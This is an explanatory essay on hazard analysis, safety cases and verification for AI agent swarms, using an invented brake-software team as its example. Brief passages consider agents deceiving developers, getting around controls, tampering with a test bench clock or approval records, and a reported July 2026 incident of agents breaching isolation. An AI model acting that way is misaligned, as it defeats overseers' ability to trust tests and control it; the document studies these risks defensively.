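Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such causes. According to the *STPA Primer*, it is based on systems theory rather than reliability theory. Thomas (2024) explains in *Intro to Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* that, in practice, engineers treat accidents as a problem of control and not just of failure. A controller acts on a process, gets feedback from it and chooses its next action using a process model, which is its representation of the process's current state. A driver who wrongly thinks the car is in reverse has an incorrect process model and can cause a crash even if nothing is broken. An agent's process model is whatever the text in its context implies about the project, and that text may be out of date.

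The analysis has four steps, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI systems. For the brake team, they would go as follows:

1. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is death or injury on the road, and the hazard is that the car does not slow down when the driver presses the pedal. She counts braking that starts too late.
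2. She draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The process under control is the approved version of the brake design and software. The design agent publishes interfaces, the coding agent submits changes, the testing agent approves them, and the project manager starts and stops runs. Feedback comes from test results and messages.
3. She takes each control action in turn and asks how it could lead to the hazard.
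4. She works out why each unsafe control action might happen, and writes the reasons up as loss scenarios.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four situations to consider in the third step. The table applies them to one control action, the testing agent's approval of a change.

| Situation | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The action does not happen | The testing agent does not approve the correction of a known braking fault, so the fault stays |
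| The action happens and causes the hazard | The testing agent approves a routine that breaks R1's limit |
| The action happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The testing agent approves a change to R1's timing before the design agent has published the new interface |
| The action lasts for the wrong time | The approval stays in force after the interface it relied on has changed |

At this stage, the analyst ignores any safeguards that might catch the unsafe action. In the fourth step, she looks for possible causes of that action. The testing agent might approve the filter too early because the design agent announced its plan only to the coding agent. The announcement might have reached the testing agent but dropped out of its context. The testing agent might also approve the filter despite the announcement, because the run cannot end until every test has passed. Or another agent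 might issue the approval through the shared account.

An instruction to wait for the new interface would do little about most of these scenarios. A better constraint would make the repository software refuse an approval while the interface is being revised, and cancel existing approvals when a new interface replaces the one they relied on. Somebody would then have to retest the filter with readings 15 milliseconds apart, which would reveal the 170-millisecond delay.

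The recent paper *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a hazard-analysis tool built on a language model and applies STPA to such tools, which are much like this team. The controllers include the model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model and a report issued with unresolved validation errors, both of which could occur in the brake team.

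Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports on a related analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. They applied three established safety methods to a typical AI developer, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published. They found a named role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit ends, but none that can withdraw the approval. Companies may well have someone in that role without disclosing it. The brake project has the same gap, because its control structure includes no action for withdrawing an approval.

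These analyses show that STPA helps people find plausible hazards they can act on. They are weaker evidence that it finds the hazards that would later cause accidents, and STPA gives no probabilities for ranking hazards. It also depends heavily on the diagram from the second step. An analyst who left the publishing of interfaces out of that diagram would have had no reason to consider an approval given before the interfaces were published.

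### A structure that the agents can change

An analyst's diagram of a swarm may be wrong a day after she finishes it, because agents can change roles. It might show the coding agent writing code and the testing agent approving it when the coding agent has already taken on a testing task.

Human teams also rearrange their work by establishing roles, changing who has authority over what, and helping one another with control tasks. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) describe this in *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory*, and see gaps in how engineers model and analyse machines that collaborate in the same way. Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, which Leveson supervised, extends STPA to such teams. The analyst examines combinations of control actions, and gaps, overlaps and transfers of authority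 between controllers. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, Kopeikin used the extension to find causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Because he was testing his own method, others need to repeat the comparison.

Role confusion also occurs in practice. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* describes a Norwegian multi-drone programme in which observers recorded unclear roles, poor communication and mismatched intent between the operators and the autonomous agents.

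The brake company could deal with the problem by having the repository software enforce fixed permissions. Only the testing agent could approve changes and only the design agent could publish interfaces, while helper agents could do neither. The diagram would then stay correct for those actions. But the testing agent's queue would grow, and forty tests were already waiting when the coding agent claimed one. Permissions also limit which actions an agent can take without limiting everything those actions can cause. The coding agent could no longer approve its own filter, but it could still wrongly tell the testing agent that the interface was final.

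Alternatively, the analyst could allow for many structures at once, but there are too many to examine individually. Five agents have 20 possible one-way links between them, and each link may or may not carry messages during a run, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, communication graphs. Adding one helper agent raises this to 30 links and about a billion graphs.

If any of five agents can do each of four jobs (design, coding, testing and approval), there are 5⁴ = 625 ways to allocate the work. Since the agents all run on the same language model, a safety analyst might treat them as interchangeable and consider only which jobs go to the same agent. That leaves 15 patterns, and a rule that no agent may approve its own code removes five. The remaining ten are few enough to analyse one by one.

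For messages, the analyst can list the information that each dangerous control action depends on and ask what would happen if that information were late, wrong or missing. She does not need to know which agent would have sent it. Assuming that every link is in use would not be cautious here, because the filter caused trouble when a message did not arrive.

I think the company should combine the two approaches. It should fix who may take the few actions that can lead directly to the hazard, and analyse the rest of the work on the assumption that it may change. The analysis will still fail if the agents invent a kind of job that is not in the diagram, such as deciding which tests to skip, so somebody has to watch for this while the agents run.

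### The Gradient Institute's two reports

An analyst writing loss scenarios needs to know how groups of agents tend to fail. In a July 2025 Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues argue that safe agents can form an unsafe group, and they describe six failure modes. The examples from the brake project are invented.

| Failure mode | What it means | In the brake project |
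|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's errors spread through the group and grow | The design agent misreads a data sheet, and the others build on the wrong figure |
| Communication failures | Agents misinterpret or lose information, or talk in circles | Two agents start R1's clock at different moments |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share weaknesses | All the reviewing agents miss the same defect |
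| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors | A reviewing agent drops a correct objection after reading two approvals |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what others know or will do | The design agent does not announce the new interface to the testing agent |
| Mixed motives | Goals that are sensible for each agent give a poor joint result | The coding agent closes tasks quickly, and the testing agent drops slow tests to keep up |

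These categories overlap. The early approval of the filter could count as a communication failure or as deficient theory of mind, depending on why the message went missing. The overlap matters little if the analyst uses the table as a source of ideas, but it would matter if she tried to count failures of each type.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing a group of agents in stages, so that it has to do well where it can't cause real damage before it is used where it can. A company might begin with simulations and then run a small pilot under observation. It would also compare the group with a suitable baseline and have people deliberately try to make it fail. They also stress validity, which here mainly means that an assessment measures what people think it measures. Because scientists understand language models poorly, Reid and colleagues advise looking for agreement between several kinds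 of evidence. The brake company could have its swarm repeat a finished project with known defects, then let it work on the cabin lights, and only then on the brakes. But good work on the lights would be weak evidence that the swarm can work on brakes, because timing hardly matters for lights.

The evidence for the six failure modes is uneven. In experiments, different language models often choose the same wrong answer, which supports monoculture collapse, and agents in discussions have abandoned correct minority answers, which supports conformity bias. Records of failed runs contain many communication failures. These studies show that the failures happen, but not how often they would happen in a brake project. Reid and colleagues call the field nascent, with no mature standards, and leave each organisation to decide how severe each failure is and how to treat it.

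The institute's next report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that work across company boundaries and distinguishes three tiers of governance. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can change the others' agents alone. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. For each risk, the report identifies who can act.

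The brake company was under singular governance until its three suppliers' swarms began to edit the same interface file. Governance is now federated, so the company cannot directly add a constraint such as "no agent may take the whole reserve" to the suppliers' agents. It has to write the constraint into a contract or enforce it in the shared file. The STPA diagram also changes, because it now includes controllers that the company does not control. The 2026 report does not cover people breaking the agreed rules, so the company would have to analyse separately what happens if a supplier ignores the contract.

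Reid and colleagues base the 2026 framework on published research and on consultation with ten named people about industry practice. They present a selection of risks, weighted by the current evidence, and list open problems for each tier. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which commissioned the work, calls the result "world-first" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). The three tiers follow from who can change which agents, so they need little experimental support. The choice of risks needs more, but there is still little experience to draw on because agents are only beginning to work across organisations.

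### Building the argument

A company has to show in its safety case that it has dealt with the hazards it found. The top claim is a statement that could be false, such as that the brakes respond in time. The context specifies where and when the claim should hold. The evidence consists of test results, records and analyses, and the argument explains why they support the claim. Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), dividing the top claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite figures from 2014 indicating that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

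It is easy to leave the argument out of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise one draft safety case for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A reader may see that the system failed to carry out some attacks in a test, but not why she should expect it to fail at others.

The following short argument uses invented figures for the invented brake team. The top claim is that braking begins within 150 milliseconds of pedal input. The context is one model of car, at temperatures from −30 to 45 °C, with the battery above a stated charge and with version 4.2 of the software, which five agents developed under fixed permissions.

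| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A. The brakes met the limit in every test | 400 timed runs, the slowest taking 143 milliseconds | Engineers measured from pedal to disc with equipment that the agents could not reach |
| B. The tests covered the conditions that delay braking most (weakest step) | A test for every loss scenario in the STPA | The STPA includes every important cause of delay |
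| C. The tested software is the software in the car | Matching fingerprints of the two files | Any change to the file would change its fingerprint |
| D. The agents took dangerous actions only as the STPA assumed | Permission settings and the log | The repository software refuses any other approval |

Claim B rests on an assumption that nobody can check directly. Suppose the filter restarts its count whenever two readings disagree. On a rough road, the driver's foot shakes, the readings disagree and the filter keeps restarting. If no loss scenario mentions rough roads, no test covers them. Claims A, C and D could all be true, every loss scenario could have its test, and the brakes could still respond late.

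A human team could make the same mistake, but the programmer who wrote the filter would probably remember that it restarts, and might mention it if asked what could delay braking. The brake company can partly make up for this. The code between the pedal signal and the brake command is short, so an engineer can read all of it and list everything that makes it wait. Somebody outside the project can also look for causes that the STPA missed. Neither step would make the list complete, so the safety case should state openly that causes may be missing, and should not use the 400 successful runs to obscure that doubt.

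### Three approaches to the safety case

Researchers at the University of York have done much of the work on safety cases for AI. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a Balanced, Integrated and Grounded argument that covers the whole system around an AI component. They want AI safety cases to keep to the established norms of being context-sensitive, traceable and proportionate to risk, whether the AI does one narrow job or runs on a general-purpose model. BIG builds on three earlier York methods: PRAISE for ethical claims, SACE for an autonomous system in its surroundings, and AMLAS for a machine-learning component (University of York, *Understanding the BIG Argument for AI safety cases*, 2025).

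BIG fits an operational swarm better than a development swarm. The university's example of a wider system is a fleet of mobile robots, whose safety case would also cover the streets where they deliver groceries. The brake company's agents, by contrast, are not part of the car. The company could still use BIG as a reminder to include the project manager's rules and the engineers' working hours in its safety case, since both affect the brakes that reach the driver.

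AERoS, which comes mainly from the University of Bristol, deals with group behaviour more closely. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, adapted AMLAS for swarms of robots whose overall behaviour emerges from their interactions. Engineers go through six stages:

1. They set the scope of the safety case.
2. They write safety requirements for the swarm.
3. They decide what data and test environments they need.
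4. They design rules for the single robots that should produce the right group behaviour.
5. They verify that behaviour.
6. They deploy the swarm and test it in real surroundings.

Each stage has an argument template that the engineers fill in with their evidence, and the six completed templates form the safety case.

The main example is a cloakroom at public events, where robots store and fetch people's coats. Some requirements apply to each robot, such as moving at less than 0.25 metres a second within 3 metres of a visitor. Others apply only to the group. For instance, the robots may come within 2 metres of a person fewer than ten times in 1,000 seconds, counted across the whole swarm. No robot can tell from its own movements whether the swarm has met that limit. Abeywickrama and colleagues also write requirements for a swarm with faulty members, such as how much worse it may perform when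 a tenth of its robots cannot communicate.

The brake company could use both ideas. A group requirement might allow at most one approval in a thousand, across all agents, to rely on an outdated interface. A requirement for a faulty swarm might limit how many more planted defects get through when one reviewing agent approves everything.

The evidence for AERoS is thin so far. One safety expert reviewed the cloakroom requirements, and the researchers checked all but one of them in a simulated laboratory measuring 4 metres by 4 metres, whereas the events could have up to 10,000 visitors. They leave a worked example of the entire process to future work. Some of the limits would also be hard to test. The swarm should have fewer than one serious collision a day, and communication faults in a tenth of the robots should raise that rate by less than 0.1%. Even if the swarm averaged one collision every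 two days, a 0.1% increase would mean one extra collision in about 2,000 days. The researchers also assume that the individual robots do not learn. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) extends the work by using AERoS-based requirements to verify a robot swarm.

Feakins and colleagues examine what AI developers have been doing. They object to safety cases that rely on tests just before release. They also oppose turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because an argument has to suit its own setting, and making a separate safety case for each stage of a model's training, which would hide how one stage affects another. They propose instead a GSN argument about two hazards: a model that deceives its developers, and one that helps people to make weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They offer it as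 an illustration and have not used it to assure a real model.

*Safety Cases* (2024), one of the works they criticise, does deal with interactions. In its framework, developers first show that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone. They then look for ways in which interactions between subsystems could cause one, and argue that these are unlikely too. This order follows from the point that safe agents can form an unsafe group, but the framework gives developers little help in finding the interactions. Developers could use STPA for the second step.

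Feakins and colleagues, BIG and AERoS agree that a safety case should cover the wider system and grow as the work proceeds. However, Ibrahim Habli is an author of all three, so an assessor should not count them as three independent opinions, just as she should not count three reviewing agents that run on one language model as independent.

### Can anyone draw the boundary?

All these methods require engineers to first decide what the system is. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student among York's safety researchers, doubts that engineers know how to do this for very capable AI. Engineers draw a boundary around the parts they control and treat everything else as the environment. If the boundary is too tight, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the engineers have to answer for risks they cannot influence. They also state the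 conditions in which the system should be safe. Long argues that applying these steps to advanced AI quickly raises unsolved scientific problems that researchers already work on in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason.

If an agent in the brake swarm can start helpers on rented computers, install new tools and write to suppliers, then the parts of the system change during the run. A program that an agent downloads, for example, becomes part of the system being analysed. The list of hazards can also be incomplete, because a more capable agent can find more ways to complete a task, including ways that nobody listed. An analyst might consider that the testing agent could approve a change too early, but not that it could rewrite the software that records approvals.

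A safety engineer could reply that no hazard list has ever been complete. Engineers update the hazard log and the safety case throughout a system's life as they learn more. Vehicle-level hazards also change much less than their causes. A car may fail to slow down for a reason nobody foresaw, but that failure was on the list from the start, and engineers can measure it without understanding the agents. The engineer can enforce a boundary around the agents by running them on computers with no outside connection. If she cannot say what the agents can reach, she should refuse to approve the system, which is a proper outcome of a safety case.

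This reply is convincing for the brakes, which people can test before anyone buys the car, but less so for an operational swarm or for agents capable enough to get around the controls. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to work in isolation from one another, so a safety case written beforehand would have described a boundary that did not hold.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear which hazardous events developers of the most advanced models should list. They also write that the severity of an event that could end humanity appears infinite, which undermines any risk calculation that multiplies severity by probability. They suggest that the British principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable eases the problem, but it is hard to see how anyone could weigh the cost of a further precaution against an infinite loss.

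The brake company's situation is less extreme, but its argument also depends on a boundary. Claim A relies on timing equipment that the agents cannot reach. If the test bench is on the same network as the repository, an agent trying to get a slow test to pass might be able to adjust the bench's clock, and the engineers would have to repeat all 400 runs.

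## Testing and formal proof before use

Much of the invented brake company's safety case relies on 400 timed runs, and the brakes responded within 150 milliseconds in every run. Even if nobody tampered with the timing equipment, 400 good runs are weak evidence about rare failures. Formal proof can go beyond this statistical limit of testing for some properties of a swarm's work, but not for others.

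### What a clean test record shows

Suppose that the brakes respond late with some fixed probability p at each press of the pedal, and that one press does not affect the next. The chance of n presses without a late response is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

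p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also gives the earlier figures of 299 trace links and 2,995 routines. For 400 runs the bound is 0.75%, so the company can be 95% confident only that the brakes are late less than once in about 133 presses. A driver in city traffic may press the pedal that many times in a day.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Civil aviation's best-known target is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate by testing, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take about 340 years.

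The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. They also note that the target formally excludes software faults. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, take a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. They calculate that testers would wait over a million years on average to see a single failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies, though budgets rarely allow more than ten.

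The same arithmetic applies to cars. Suppose a million cars carry the invented brake controller and each is driven 300 hours a year. If the software failed once in a hundred million hours, there would be about three failures a year across all the cars. To demonstrate that rate beforehand, the company would need 300 million hours of testing without a failure, as much driving as all its customers do in a year.

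Repairing faults as they appear does not avoid the problem, because the frequent faults show up first and each later repair improves the software less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the testers had run the software for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures for 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a run of tests without failure is evidence only about the version tested. If an agent rewrites the brake routine after run 400, the count of failure-free runs restarts at zero unless somebody can show that the change cannot affect the timing.

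Testing can still support more modest claims. An automated bench that pressed the pedal every ten seconds could complete about three million runs in a year, enough to bound the rate of late responses at one in a million. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends such probabilistic testing for software at the standard's strictest level, but recognises that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

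### Swarm runs as trials

The rule of three applies only when trials are independent, alike and representative of real use. Tests of a brake routine that no longer changes can nearly meet these conditions if the testers choose pedal movements, temperatures and battery charge levels in the proportions that drivers will encounter.

To estimate how often the swarm produces faulty brake software, the company has to count each complete run as one trial, but the runs may share causes of failure. Suppose the company carries out 300 runs over ten nights, and all the runs on one night start from the same notes. If a misleading note would spoil every run that night, the company effectively has only ten trials. Ten trials without a failure bound the failure rate at 26%, whereas 300 independent ones would bound it at 1%.

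An agent's path can also vary from run to run, and a change to a prompt, model or interface can alter behaviour that developers had already accepted, according to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers on how developers build and maintain agents. Runs made before such a change tested a different system. An update may even arrive during a trial. The survey reports that when Anthropic updated a multi-agent research product, it kept the old and new versions running side by side because some agents were partway through their work.

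### The need for an oracle

Every trial also needs an "oracle", the testers' term for a trusted way to tell a right result from a wrong one. Butler and Finelli point out that judging an answer often takes much longer than producing it, so the testing times above are too low.

For R1, the oracle is a clock that starts when the pedal has moved three millimetres and stops when the pads press on the disc. For the C compiler, the oracle was GCC. Most of what a development swarm writes has no oracle. A hazard analysis can be clear, consistent and well formatted but still omit a fatal hazard, and no instrument will detect the omission.

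Testers who lack a complete oracle can sometimes check how results relate to one another. Perhaps nobody can say exactly how much force each pedal position should produce on every road, but pressing harder should never brake the car less. This check would reject a routine that releases the brakes near the end of the pedal's travel, but not one that always applies half the right force.

The effect of a poor oracle depends on how it errs. If it misses half of all failures at random, testers need twice as many clean trials for the same bound, but if it cannot detect one kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal it. For example, a clock that starts 30 milliseconds late, when the computer receives the pedal signal, will accept every response up to 180 milliseconds, even though the limit is 150.

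Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and found that faster, cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. With that much testing, the doubt is more about whether the oracle and the equipment that runs the tests can be trusted. Agents add to this doubt because they can write thousands of tests overnight, and each test includes a judgement about the right answer.

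### How model checking works

For a small enough program, a tester can try every input. Suppose the brake routine uses three pedal readings, each with 4,096 possible values. There are about 69 billion combinations, and a computer trying a million a second would finish in 19 hours. If the routine used four readings, the same computer would need almost nine years. Engineers can sometimes cover all the cases by reasoning about them instead, which is what formal proof means here.

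Model checking automates one form of this reasoning. An engineer describes the states a system can be in, the steps that lead from one state to another, and a property that should hold. A program called a model checker then explores every state the description allows. If it finds a sequence of steps that breaks the property, it prints that sequence, called a counterexample.

A model checker can find the fault in the invented pedal filter, which waits for two confirming readings and restarts its count when readings disagree. The filter's description needs only the count so far and whether the next reading agrees. The property to check is that the command goes out within three readings of the pedal's movement. The model checker prints an endless loop in which a reading disagrees each time the count reaches 1, so the count returns to 0 and the command never goes out. This is the rough-road fault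 that the 400 timed runs missed, and the engineer who wrote the description did not have to think of rough roads to find it.

The number of states grows very quickly when several parts run at once. Ten agents with ten states each have 10¹⁰, or ten billion, joint states, and an eleventh agent raises this to a hundred billion. Messages between agents add more states. Ten agents have 90 one-way links, and if each link may or may not hold an undelivered message, the total is multiplied by 2⁹⁰, about a billion billion billion.

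Model checkers can reduce the work when agents are interchangeable, because they only need to track how many agents are in each state. For ten agents with ten states each, this reduces the ten billion joint states to 92,378. But agents with different permissions are not interchangeable, and an agent built on a language model has more than ten states, since its state includes all the text in its context.

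Engineers can avoid this last problem by assuming that the language model might output anything and checking only the ordinary software around it. The brake team's description would cover the repository's rules for approvals and interfaces, and would allow any agent to request any action at any time. The model checker would soon find that an old approval can stay in force after a new interface appears. If the company makes the repository cancel such approvals and the model checker then finds no sequence of actions that leaves one in force, the result holds whatever the agents write to one another.

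### Contracts between components

Engineers can also check components one at a time instead of checking their joint states. In an assume-guarantee contract, a component guarantees a result as long as its surroundings meet stated assumptions. The table splits R1 this way, using the original budget.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal sensor | Supply voltage within limits | A signal within 10 milliseconds of pedal input |
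| Message to the computer | Network traffic below a set level | Delivery within 20 milliseconds |
| Computation | A new reading every 5 milliseconds | A brake command within 20 milliseconds |
| Message to the wheels | Network traffic below a set level | Delivery within 20 milliseconds |
| Motors | Temperature and battery charge within limits | Pads pressing on the discs within 60 milliseconds |

To prove that the whole system meets R1, engineers then show that each component keeps its own contract. They also show that the guarantees together imply R1, which is true because the delays total 130 milliseconds. Finally, they show that every assumption follows either from another component's guarantee or from the conditions in which the company says the car will work. For ten components with ten states each, this means checking about 100 states instead of ten billion, plus comparing the contracts.

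The last part of the proof would have caught a fault that the budget program missed. With the filter and the slower sensor combined, the budget still added up to 150, although the real delay was 170. The contract for the computation assumes a reading every 5 milliseconds, but the new interface provides one only every 15, so comparing the contracts would have revealed the mismatch before anybody ran the software.

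Contracts can also give false assurance if they depend on each other in a circle. For example, the sensor might guarantee a reading whenever the computer requests one, while the computer guarantees a request whenever it has just received a reading. If neither ever sends anything, neither has broken its contract. Engineers usually deal with this by making each guarantee depend only on what the other component did earlier, and by proving separately that the first step happens.

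### What engineers can prove about a swarm

The components in that table have measurable inputs and outputs, but an agent communicates in ordinary sentences. Engineers can therefore prove things mainly about the software that controls the agent's actions, or about the code it produces.

| Claim about the invented brake team | Can engineers prove it? | What the proof depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Only the testing agent can approve a change | Yes | The repository enforces the permissions, and no agent can use another's account |
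| Every approval comes after the latest interface | Yes | Agents can publish interfaces only through the repository |
| The team never exceeds eight agents or its budget | Yes | One program starts every agent and counts every call |
| The brake routine never writes outside its own memory | Yes | The compiler and processor behave as described |
| The testing agent understood that the interface was not final | No | There is no formal definition of understanding to check against |

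Software can confirm that the message about the interface arrived before the approval and that the testing agent's reply quoted the right version number. The agent could pass these checks and still approve the filter as if the interface were final. The company can estimate how often that happens by testing, subject to the usual limits of testing. It would be better to have the repository block the approval until the interface is final, so that safety no longer depends on whether the agent understood the message.

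Proofs about generated code are more promising because a programming language has exact rules. In the language Dafny, a programmer writes conditions that must hold before and after each routine, and a verifier checks the code against them before compilation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one language-model system produced correct proofs for 86% of the problems in a Dafny benchmark. A failed proof wastes time but is not dangerous, because the verifier rejects it. A weak condition is more dangerous. If the coding agent requires only that the brake command lie between zero and full force, a routine that always outputs zero will pass. Somebody therefore has to read the conditions, but they are usually much shorter than the code.

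Littlewood and Strigini object more generally that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings rather than the product in the real world. The description may leave out a worn connector or an overheating chip. Proofs can also contain mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini complain in their 2011 article that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, so it is hard to say how much confidence a proof deserves.

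### A survey of 38 studies

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour by agents. They regard specification as the main bottleneck. In one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, and 96.1% of its translations had correct grammar but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases. A model checker that starts from a wrong translation can correctly report that it found no violation, and engineers may then trust an unsafe system. A formal version of R1 that starts timing at the computer would have this effect for the brake team.

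The verification studies mostly cover small or fixed arrangements. The verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while a long software task can involve hundreds. The tool AgentProof checks a diagram of which agent hands work to which, and takes less than a second for diagrams with up to 5,000 points. It found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows, and 55% broke a rule about human approval. However, it needs the complete diagram in advance, which a designer can supply for an orchestrated pipeline but not for a swarm. Dantas and colleagues list verifying several interacting agents as an open problem.

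The evidence is thin. Dantas and colleagues graded nine principal claims and gave seven of them, including the translation figures, the lowest rating for certainty. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, so its score is a poor guide to how well current agents translate requirements. The review also missed relevant papers. Three of its authors repeated the search in September 2026 and found eleven more that they judged eligible, ten of which predated the original search. Even a rare mistranslation of R1 could still invalidate every proof based on it, so the argument about wrong translations does not depend on the percentages.

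### ANTS and DEVS

In the 2000s, NASA researchers tried to verify a swarm of spacecraft. The Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS) was a mission concept in which about a thousand small spacecraft would explore the asteroid belt. Workers would each carry one instrument, leaders would decide what to study, and messengers would relay information. Christopher Rouff, Michael Hinchey and their colleagues described parts of the mission in four formal notations. One was good for describing messages between spacecraft, another for priorities and probabilities, and another for what a spacecraft remembers. The researchers concluded that no single notation covered everything needed to predict the swarm's behaviour, and proposed combining notations.

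ANTS never flew, so nobody has compared the predictions with a real mission. The work is still useful to compare with AI agents. The researchers could list the kinds of message a leader might receive and how it should respond to each, which nobody can do for agents that exchange free text. Even with that advantage, they found a thousand spacecraft too complex for any one method.

A newer proposal uses the Discrete Event System Specification (DEVS), which Bernard Zeigler introduced in the 1970s. A DEVS model of a component lists its states, how long it stays in each if no message arrives, what it does when that time runs out, how it reacts to an incoming message, and what it sends. Joining several DEVS models produces another DEVS model, so engineers can build a large model from smaller ones. A model of the brake team could show how long tests wait if the testing agent takes ten minutes on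 each, or what happens when a new interface arrives during a review.

Philipbar and Wach apply DEVS to AI agents in "DEVS-Based Agentic AI Swarms", which INCOSE's magazine listed in June 2026 as accepted for the organisation's international symposium. The paper's full title mentions both rapid development and verification. DEVS is mainly a way of simulating systems, and a simulation covers only the sequences that engineers run. To check every sequence, they must restrict the model to a manageable number of states. Either way, they must decide what the language model inside each component might output. DEVS can represent the time and type of a message much more easily than its meaning.

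### Validating layer by layer

In the article that introduced their swarms, Wach and colleagues argue that engineers cannot validate a swarm only as a whole. They describe a stack in which swarms rest on agents, agents on language models, and language models on earlier methods such as machine learning and formal rules. Each layer, they write, needs its own form of validation, such as inspecting the rules or testing a model on data not used to train it. They want INCOSE's working groups to turn this into a community standard. They also acknowledge that "the regimes need to compose" and call this an open research programme.

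The proposal works best where the layers are separate parts. In the brake project, engineers can inspect the shared vocabulary, test the parser and check the repository's permissions, and each check removes a possible cause of failure. But some of the layers are stages in the history of AI rather than parts of the swarm. Language models developed out of earlier machine learning, yet they usually contain no separate older model that an engineer could take out and test.

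Verifying that the layers work together is harder than verifying each one alone. The swarm can fail even if every layer passes its own tests, for the same reason that safe agents can form an unsafe group. Work on contracts suggests that, to connect the layers, each layer's guarantee must be at least as strong as what the layer above assumes, and must hold for the inputs that layer will actually send.

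An average score on a test set does not meet this condition. Suppose that the language model misreads one message in a thousand in its tests. If a run of the swarm involves 5,000 messages and the errors are independent, the chance of a run without a misreading is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

so more than 99% of runs will contain at least one. The actual rate may also be higher, because the other agents write the messages and may write kinds that the tests did not include. The company therefore needs a swarm that remains safe when an agent misreads a message. If the repository refuses every dangerous action whatever the agents believe, the layer above no longer has to assume anything about the language model's reading.

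Where a probability of failure remains, engineers can add the layers' failure rates instead of multiplying them. The chance that at least one layer breaks its guarantee is never more than the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures are related. If three layers each fail in at most one run in a thousand, at least one guarantee will break in at most three runs in a thousand. Adding the rates avoids the manager's earlier mistake of assuming his reviewers failed independently. However, this method is valid only if the company measured each rate under the swarm's conditions and the three guarantees together are enough for safety.

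### Trials on the clinical model

Wach and colleagues also propose validating agentic tools through a programme modelled on early-phase clinical trials, so that organisations adopt them on evidence rather than impressions. In these trials, researchers first give a new drug to a few people to see whether it is safe and at what dose, then look for signs that it works. They write down beforehand what they will measure and when they will stop.

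Ge and colleagues found that controlled evaluations of agents are common, but evidence from real engineering work or long periods of use is limited. Engineers could test the brake swarm on ten finished projects with known defects, state in advance how many defects it may leave, and publish the result even if it is bad. This would add fixed criteria and public reporting to the staged testing that Reid and colleagues recommend.

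Ten projects would reveal gross problems. If the swarm produced a dangerous fault in one project out of five, the trial would have an 89% chance of showing it at least once. Success would prove much less. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all of n earlier projects. For somebody who starts with no other knowledge of the method, the expected probability that it succeeds again is

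(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes in ten projects, the estimated probability that the next project succeeds is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones.

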